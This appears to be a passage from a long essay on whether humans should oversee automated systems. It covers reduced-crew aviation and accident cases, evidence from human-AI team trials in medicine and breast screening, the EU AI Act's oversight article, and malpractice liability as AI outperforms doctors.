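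Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reported in January 2025 that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study came out in June, the agency paused work on new rules until cockpits improve. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it wants systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) adds that EASA thinks more research is needed.

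One alternative is a second pilot on the ground who could help several aircraft and concentrate on one in an emergency. Sarter and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Lachter and others seated two pilots in separate rooms. The pilots performed about as well as when they sat together, but they were less sure who was doing what because they couldn't see each other's hands. The result is encouraging, but the pilots didn't have to worry about losing the connection.

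A machine can be reliable enough to take over from a lone pilot in an emergency but far too unreliable to replace pilots altogether. Suppose a lone pilot collapses on one flight in a million, and the emergency system then fails one time in 100. That adds one crash in 100 million flights. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day. If the same system flew all of them and failed on one flight in 100, more than 1,000 aircraft would crash every day.

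### Accidents that both sides cite

In June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched off and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

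The pitot tubes on Flight 447 cleared within about a minute. If the pilots had simply held the nose angle and engine power steady, they would almost certainly have survived, and a program could have done that. The accident is a strong argument for automation that doesn't hand over control in a crisis, particularly to pilots who seldom fly by hand at high altitude. But the automation of the day could only respond to the fault by handing control to the crew, and other crews on the same type of aircraft had experienced that fault and flown on safely.

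Germanwings Flight 9525 is the clearest case of a pilot endangering a flight. In March 2015 the captain of an A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, whose doctors had judged him unfit to work, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft crashed into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in much the same way, killing 33 people.

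A pilotless aircraft would have no pilot to crash it deliberately, as Andreas Lubitz did with a Germanwings flight in 2015, though someone on the ground or a hacker might be able to send it a fatal command. A lone pilot would have the cockpit to himself for hours. The most obvious remedy is to keep both pilots and build aircraft that override any command to fly into a mountain.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can go wrong when software overrides pilots. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose if the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who lost control. In March 2019, a false sensor reading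 triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

No simple rule giving final control to either the pilot or the machine would have saved all three flights, because Lubitz should not have been able to override the machine and the MAX pilots should have been able to do so easily. A machine that can overrule a suicidal pilot needs sensors good enough that it won't overrule a sane one. With two sensors, MCAS could at least have detected that something was wrong when their readings disagreed.

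The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor and landed safely. In 2008, bad sensor data and a software defect made the computers on a Qantas A330 pitch the nose down twice. The first dive threw people around the cabin, and 12 were seriously injured. The pilots recovered from each dive within about 20 seconds and landed the aircraft by hand.

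Sarter and colleagues also describe Qantas Flight 32, an A380 that left Singapore for Sydney in November 2010. A badly made oil pipe cracked and started a fire in an engine. A turbine disc broke loose, and pieces of the engine tore through the wing, damaging the fuel, hydraulic and braking systems. The crew faced more than 50 failures and 137 alerts on their display. They decided which alerts mattered and chose not to move fuel between the wings, because they no longer trusted the fuel system. One of them went into the cabin to look at the wing.

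The landing-distance software couldn't produce an answer until the crew changed the runway setting from wet to dry, which they knew was correct. It then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. The autopilot disconnected twice during the approach, so the captain landed by hand. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

The software of 2010 couldn't have handled the Qantas 32 emergency alone. But the flight had five pilots on the flight deck, including two who were there to check performance, and they had plenty of time and fuel. A future system might sort the alerts faster, and a camera could inspect the wing. The incident is therefore strong evidence against removing pilots from the aircraft of that time, but only modest evidence about what engineers could build next.

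### The failures that pilots catch

Human error has played a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and people often cite this figure to argue for removing pilots. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the accidents that pilots prevent. Pilots told Holbrook and colleagues that they see coping with problems such as faulty warnings as part of the job, not something to report.

Investigators can also exaggerate the pilots' share, because they work backwards from a crash and pilots are often the last people who could have stopped it. Sarter and colleagues argue that this biases the statistics against pilots. Their own report has the opposite bias, because they chose 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented something worse. One was Air Transat Flight 236, whose pilots glided to a landing in the Azores in 2001 after a leak emptied the tanks. Portuguese investigators found that the same pilots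 had earlier opened a valve that let good fuel drain away through the leak, so it would be hard to count them only as a cause of the accident or only as the people who prevented a worse one.

Researchers at NASA have tried to estimate the missing number. Holbrook and Null combine the 80% figure with observations suggesting that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) sets out the result. From 2007 to 2016 the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. The steps are:

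1. Pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of those 629,000 flights, which is about 126,000 flights per accident.
2. Human error contributed to only 80% of accidents, so there were 126,000 ÷ 0.8, or about 157,000, such flights for each accident involving human error.

The article concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each of those accidents. Not every intervention prevented a crash, since many malfunctions are minor and some would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. But even if only one malfunction in 1,000 would have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one they contributed to. They would do more harm than good only if fewer than one in 157,000 would have ended in an accident.

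A machine built to fly alone would replace the pilots, but that calculation compares them with an empty cockpit. Suppose 100 of the 157,000 malfunctions would each have caused an accident if nobody had responded. The pilots handled all 100 and contributed to one other accident. A machine that avoided that accident and made no new mistakes would have to handle 99 of the 100 to match them. If it handled 95, there would be five accidents instead of one.

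Nobody knows the real figures, which is a good reason to collect them before designing aircraft to fly without pilots. According to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, researchers at NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, have begun to analyse video of simulator sessions to identify what crews do well. Airlines could also examine recordings of ordinary flights and use a simulator to test what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing.

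### How many flights it would take to prove

Nobody has shown that any machine outperforms an airline crew over whole flights. Machines do better at particular tasks, such as holding an altitude for hours or landing in thick fog. But crews have been on board to handle whatever the machines couldn't, so both have contributed to the safety record of automated airliners.

Enough flights without a fatal accident could show that a pilotless airliner is safe. If the risk of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of none in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* flights without a fatal accident, statisticians can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in 5 million would therefore take 15 million flights without a fatal accident.

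Airlines are now slightly safer than that. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Three times 5.6 million is 16.8 million flights, more than five months of airline traffic worldwide. A fleet of 500 pilotless aircraft, each making four flights a day, would need 23 years to fly that many. One fatal accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 27 million flights, or 36 years.

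A safer machine could easily fail this test through bad luck:

| True safety of the machine | Fatal accidents expected in 16.8 million flights | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Half as safe as today's airlines | 6 | 0.2% |
| Equally safe | 3 | 5% |
| Twice as safe | 1.5 | 22% |
| Five times as safe | 0.6 | 55% |
| Ten times as safe | 0.3 | 74% |

Even if a machine halved the number of fatal accidents, the accident record would fail about four times out of five to show that it was safer. If regulators insisted on this proof, they might keep human pilots for decades after machines had become safer. Without it, they would have to rely on something other than the accident record.

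Counting less serious accidents, which are more common, could show an improvement sooner. IATA's five-year average is 1.27 accidents of all kinds per million flights, so about 2.4 million flights without an accident would show an improvement. The most common types in 2025 included tail strikes and aircraft running off the runway, and machines might well reduce both. But a machine that landed better than any pilot could still be unable to cope if an engine failure tore a hole in the wing. Simulators can test for that kind of failure, provided somebody has thought of it. They also have to be updated as new threats appear. IATA says that reported cases of spoofing, in which somebody transmits false satellite-navigation signals, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025.

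As with drivers, accident rates vary widely around the average. In 2025, IATA member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 3.09. A machine with one accident per million flights would be safer than the second group but less safe than the first. Some of that gap must come from airports, maintenance and types of aircraft, which would affect a machine too. A worldwide ban on pilots based on the average could still make the safest airlines more dangerous.

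Those who favour smaller crews can reply that regulators didn't demand so much proof the last time crews shrank. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets, although ALPA had campaigned for three. Fatal accidents became rarer as two-pilot aircraft became standard, though engines, training and air traffic control were improving too. This is a reason not to assume that the unions are right this time. But the two remaining pilots could still check each other's work and take over if one collapsed, and cutting the crew to one or none would remove both safeguards.

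A more practical test would let the new system fly whole flights with two pilots on board and record every time they stepped in. Engineers could then replay each case in a simulator to see whether the system would have flown safely without them. If pilots stepped in on one flight in 1,000, a million flights would provide 1,000 cases to study, even though they would probably include no fatal accidents. The manufacturer would have to repeat much of the work after any major software change, but it wouldn't have to wait 23 years for an answer.

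## Whether human review makes automated decisions better or worse

Whether human review improves automated decisions depends on how often the reviewer's interventions help and how often they do harm. A pilot who takes over from a computer can save an aircraft or endanger one that was flying safely, and a doctor who overrules a machine's diagnosis can help or harm the patient.

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Together they are right with probability

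*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts errors that the reviewer corrects. Review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*, which means *a* must be below *c*/(*c* + *f*).

The table applies this to a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs. A reviewer who corrects 30% of errors would help only if their rate of wrong overrides were below the figure in the last column.

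| Machine alone | Machine with this reviewer | Review helps if wrong overrides are below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 69% | 20% |
| 80% right | 82% | 7.5% |
| 90% right | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 99% right | 94.4% | 0.3% |

In 1,000 decisions by the machine that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors but makes 45 of the 900 correct outputs wrong. The reviewer improves the results of any machine that is right less than about 86% of the time and worsens the results of a more accurate one. Emanuel's calculation for an AI that is right 99.9% of the time is an extreme case of the same effect.

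The formula counts all errors as equally bad. With the machine that is 99% accurate, a more careful reviewer who wrongly overrides only 1% of correct outputs introduces about ten errors in 1,000 decisions and corrects three. That review is clearly worthwhile if it prevents three plane crashes and causes ten unnecessary diversions, but it does more harm than good if all thirteen errors are wrong doses of the same drug.

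The two rates also change with circumstances. A reviewer who has just watched the machine get 200 cases right will probably catch fewer errors than one who has just seen it make a mistake.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Emanuel and his co-authors rely largely on a meta-analysis for their claim that doctors worsen the results of a machine that outperforms them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

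Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results measured in different ways by using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

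People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these are mostly experiments on human review.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tests that show how this happens. The same researchers ran both, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In the other, people identified birds and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

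By the formula, if participants wrongly overrode 10% of the AI's correct answers on hotel reviews, they corrected only about 12% of its errors. If they wrongly overrode 5% on birds, they corrected about 76%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, human review would be least useful where machines outperform people the most.

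The results varied greatly between experiments, many participants were students or people doing small jobs online, and at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may know much better than a student judging hotel reviews when to distrust a machine.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They found 420 papers, but only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone or AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact figure therefore deserves less confidence than the earlier one, although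 the two analyses agree strikingly well.

According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Emanuel and his co-authors also cite, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. That is a good reason to ask what the doctor adds, but it doesn't show that doctors make the AI's results worse.

A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve decisions if the person doesn't have the final say. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a task in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies better than human experts did. A statistical formula that combined their answers, giving more weight to more confident ones, did better than the models alone. This works if people's confidence tracks their accuracy and if people and models find different questions hard.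 It is Meehl's old result with the expert's opinion added to the formula's inputs. A hospital could use a doctor's diagnosis in the same way, but the doctor would no longer have the final say.

### Doctors with a language model

Trials that randomly assign doctors to work with or without a language model are more relevant here. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

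Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors asked the AI poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their own judgment. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

Doctors did better in later trials. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported on 92 doctors who had to decide how to manage patients, which involves more judgement than naming a disease. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Another 2025 trial used a version of GPT-4 that compared its answer with the doctor's and pointed out where they differed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, against 75% with ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to show that it outperforms doctors who use it.

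Two trials from 2026 are more realistic in some respects. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some, an AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' three best guesses included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the AI and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without the AI weren't allowed to look anything up, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

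In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from Google's language model AMIE. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had been made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. They found important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

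The cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's mistakes. In one case AMIE reported that two measurements of how well a heart was pumping conflicted, so one had to be wrong. A cardiologist saw from the patient's chart that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE hadn't been given the dates, and it had only written reports of the scans, while the cardiologists could see the originals. Reviewers are well placed to correct errors caused by missing information, but a hospital could also prevent this one by giving the AI the dates.

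Neither of the 2026 trials included patients assessed by the AI alone, so they can't show whether the doctors improved on it. They do show that doctors can do better with AI, which is enough to justify giving it to them. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on doctors working with these models and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Emanuel's claim that doctors worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms them is a reasonable bet given the general pattern. Among the trials of doctors using language models, Goh's first fits the claim well, but the two from 2025 are about as compatible with doctors making no difference.

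### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong outputs, which lowers *c*, or by rejecting correct ones, which raises *f*. Psychologists call the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion.

In the clearest experiment on automation bias that Sánchez found, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw ratings that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

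| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms. They also departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions, so they trusted the system both too much and too little. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. By the formula, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%, so only the most experienced group would have done better than someone who copied every suggestion.

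Real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient was at risk in the experiment, so the size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

Reviewers can also miss what a machine fails to flag. Unlike a wrong warning, a missing one gives them no reason to look again. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the typical reader spotted 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% with an AI that had missed those cancers.

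Algorithm aversion got its name from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In one, participants used business students' application files to forecast how well the students would do. They then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts.

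Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find such an aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Pride may be part of the reason. But experts have also spent years learning that initial findings from a test or a junior colleague can be wrong, and the habit of doubting them is usually useful.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion call for nearly opposite remedies. To keep doctors from trusting the AI too much, a hospital might warn them that it makes mistakes, have them write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and include some deliberately wrong answers to keep them alert. A hospital worried that doctors trust the AI too little would publish its track record and make them justify each override.

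Suppose a warning makes doctors correct 50% of a machine's errors rather than 30%, but also makes them wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs rather than 1%. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the warning raises the joint accuracy of doctor and machine from 85.2% to 87.6%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the warning lowers joint accuracy from about 95.6% to 94.7%. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its AI is to tell whether the warning would help.

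Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate mistakes still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the mistakes, but it didn't eliminate it.

Aviation has banned one dangerous kind of human override. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the collision-avoidance system on a Russian airliner issued an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo jet that was descending on its own system's instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules, which were ambiguous at the time, now require pilots to follow the system. This makes sense because the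 systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions and the crew has only seconds to decide.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A doctor who could change an AI's insulin dose by up to 5% might accept the AI more readily and could do little harm. But she couldn't correct a dose ten times too high, so she would need another way to stop it.

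### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for people and AI working together comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

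Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with its earlier findings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
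| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, about as expected from the design. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a single reader read roughly 90% of the mammograms. If two radiologists read every mammogram, 100 women would require 200 readings, and the new arrangement needs about 110.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. They matter because a system could find more cancers in total by finding many harmless ones, while still missing those that grow fast. The trial showed that the interval cancer rate was no worse with AI, within a margin chosen in advance, with little more than half the work. AusDoc reported in its headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, but the difference could be chance, since the data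 are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Nobody has yet measured whether fewer women die, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble.

Results elsewhere are similar, though the studies had weaker designs. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it. When Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

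MASAI used AI to decide which cases warranted a second reader. To see why this can work, suppose a machine gets 99% of 900 easy cases and 80% of 100 hard ones right, for a total of 971. A reviewer corrects half its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. If the reviewer checks everything, the total falls to about 937, because the reviewer adds more errors in the easy cases than they correct overall. If the reviewer checks only the hard cases, the total rises to 977. This approach requires the machine to identify the hard cases, but not to get them right.

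Sánchez suggests that the team also succeeded because the AI's work was easy to check. A radiologist can judge a spot the AI marks on a mammogram in a few seconds, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as working it out from scratch. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why radiologists gained so much from AI and the doctors in Goh's first trial gained almost nothing.

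Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when they divided the work, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the result.

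MASAI's main change was to remove one of the two human readers from about nine mammograms in ten. No group in the trial had the AI read alone, so it can't show that human review is better than autonomous AI. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did estimate how AI would perform alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse. Even in that trial, radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms before calling anyone back. The evidence from breast screening therefore supports keeping a radiologist for now, and Emanuel and his co-authors are right to treat radiology as an exception. The evidence that every mammogram needs two radiologists is much weaker.

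### What European law asks of overseers

A legislature that requires human oversight is counting on overseers to perform more like the MASAI radiologists than like the people judging hotel reviews. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems used to decide who gets public benefits.

Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

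- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

Under another article, whoever uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and step in when needed. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, but the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI.

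None of this applies yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 addresses automation bias but not the opposite failure, rejecting correct outputs, which it guarantees reviewers the power to do. It also doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseer improves the results. A hospital could meet every item on the list with a doctor who lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. One could argue that such oversight isn't "effective", but the hospital wouldn't know the doctor was making the results worse unless it compared the doctor's decisions with the machine's.

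Making overseers aware of automation bias also seems to offer little protection, since physicians in the trial reasoned less accurately when given deliberately wrong suggestions, even though they had completed a course on AI. Requiring hospitals to test reviewers with known errors would do more, because hospitals could use the resulting estimates of *c* and *f* to choose which decisions to review.

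Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's output, and explanations and training haven't reliably helped.

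Green thinks policies that require human oversight can be worse than useless because they legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a city wants to use a program to decide which families its child-protection staff should investigate, and critics show that the program is often wrong. The city can promise that a social worker will review every recommendation. The program then looks safe enough to buy, although the social worker corrects few of its mistakes and takes the blame for the rest. Without that promise, the city might have had to fix the program or give it up.

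He would reverse the burden of proof. Before the public and its representatives approved an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. This seems right, and it doesn't assume that oversight always fails. MASAI would easily meet the second requirement. A plan for one doctor to approve 600 AI prescriptions per shift would not, nor would the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn about.

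The objection also applies to medical associations that want a doctor to oversee every AI. If a hospital buys an AI it would otherwise have thought too unreliable because a doctor will oversee it, patients may be less safe than if the hospital had been required to judge the AI on its own record. But Green's argument is about flawed algorithms, so it gives no reason to remove a person from a system that works well, unless the person makes it worse.

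### Stopping, auditing and contesting

Defenders of oversight can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. People also oversee machines so that someone can stop a system that has gone wrong, find out whether it works, and hear from the people it has harmed. A study that counts correct diagnoses doesn't measure any of this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them.

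The reply is correct, but it supports a different kind of oversight from the one doctors' organisations usually ask for. Epic's sepsis warning system shows the difference. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, as Sánchez reports.

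Doctors and nurses received all of those alerts and were free to ignore them. They didn't discover how bad the system was, because each of them saw one patient at a time. A false alarm looks the same whether it is one of a few or one of thousands, and nobody receives an alert about a patient the system has missed. The researchers found the problem by comparing the system's predictions with what happened to the patients. This comparison takes data and time but doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions.

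Stopping a system doesn't require that either. Utah's officials took two drugs off Doctronic's list after doctors objected, which protected every later patient, whereas a doctor who overrode one renewal of flecainide would have protected only that patient. But whoever has the power to stop a system must be able to act quickly, and somebody must be ready to treat the patients in the meantime. A hospital that had dismissed all its diagnosticians might have to keep a faulty machine running because nobody could take over diagnosis.

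Human review is best suited to letting people contest decisions, because those who complain have often noticed a real mistake. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99% of them right. If the reviewer from the beginning of this section checked them all, she would correct 30 errors and overturn 495 correct decisions. If she instead reviewed only 200 decisions that people had contested, and the machine was wrong about 50 of those, she would correct 15 errors and overturn about eight correct decisions.

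A reviewer would do even better if the people who complained gave her information the machine didn't have, such as the fact that the file belonged to somebody else. But a patient whose cancer the machine has missed has no reason to complain until she feels ill, so a hospital that relied on complaints alone would discover its worst mistakes later than its other ones.

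## How liability could push professionals out and what would be lost

Doctors could lose the work of diagnosis without any legislature forbidding it, if hospitals that still relied on them kept losing lawsuits. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, explain how this might happen. Their argument resembles Sparrow and Howard's prediction that lawsuits will help to end human driving, but Sparrow and Howard welcome that outcome, whereas Froomkin and his co-authors fear theirs. The steps are:

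1. A machine becomes measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, such as reading scans.
2. Using it becomes part of the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a competent professional. A hospital that relies on a doctor alone is then liable for mistakes the machine would have avoided.
3. At first, hospitals pay for both the machine and a doctor to check it. To save money, they give each doctor more and more cases to check. Eventually the checks are too hurried to be worth much, and hospitals and insurers stop paying for them.
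4. Students avoid the specialty, so few people learn to diagnose without the machine.
5. Developers run short of fresh human diagnoses for training and testing new versions. The machine learns mainly from cases it diagnosed itself, and its mistakes become harder to notice.

Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident the machine was still as good as when it replaced the doctors, and that it might stop improving. They don't claim that it must get worse.

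### How an ordinary practice becomes negligent

In 1928 the tugboat T.J. Hooper sailed along the American Atlantic coast without a working radio, so its crew missed the storm warnings. Few rules of the trade required a radio, and many tugs had none. Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the owners were negligent anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. In a later case he suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

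Suppose having a machine read a scan costs $20 and prevents one missed cancer in every 2,000 scans, and a missed cancer causes $500,000 of harm. Each reading prevents $250 of harm on average, so a hospital that didn't use the machine would be negligent under Hand's test.

American courts used to ask only whether doctors had done what other doctors usually did. By 2009 almost half the states asked instead what a reasonable doctor would do. Washington's Supreme Court had gone further in 1974, when it held that eye doctors should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. No other court followed that decision directly, but Froomkin and colleagues see it as a sign of what was coming.

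They expect AI to become standard faster than most medical inventions, because a hospital can send scans to a program running elsewhere without installing an expensive machine.

Courts can also settle on a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronically monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve both deaths in labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that hope, but patients kept winning lawsuits based on it. The same could happen with an AI that beats doctors on simulated cases and then fails to improve patients' health.

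A machine that outperforms doctors doesn't immediately make them legally unnecessary. The standard of care should require both as long as a doctor using the machine does better than the machine alone, unless the doctor costs too much.

### Courts, juries and insurers in 2026

No court or insurer yet appears to treat a doctor's failure to use AI as negligence in itself. Experts say there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

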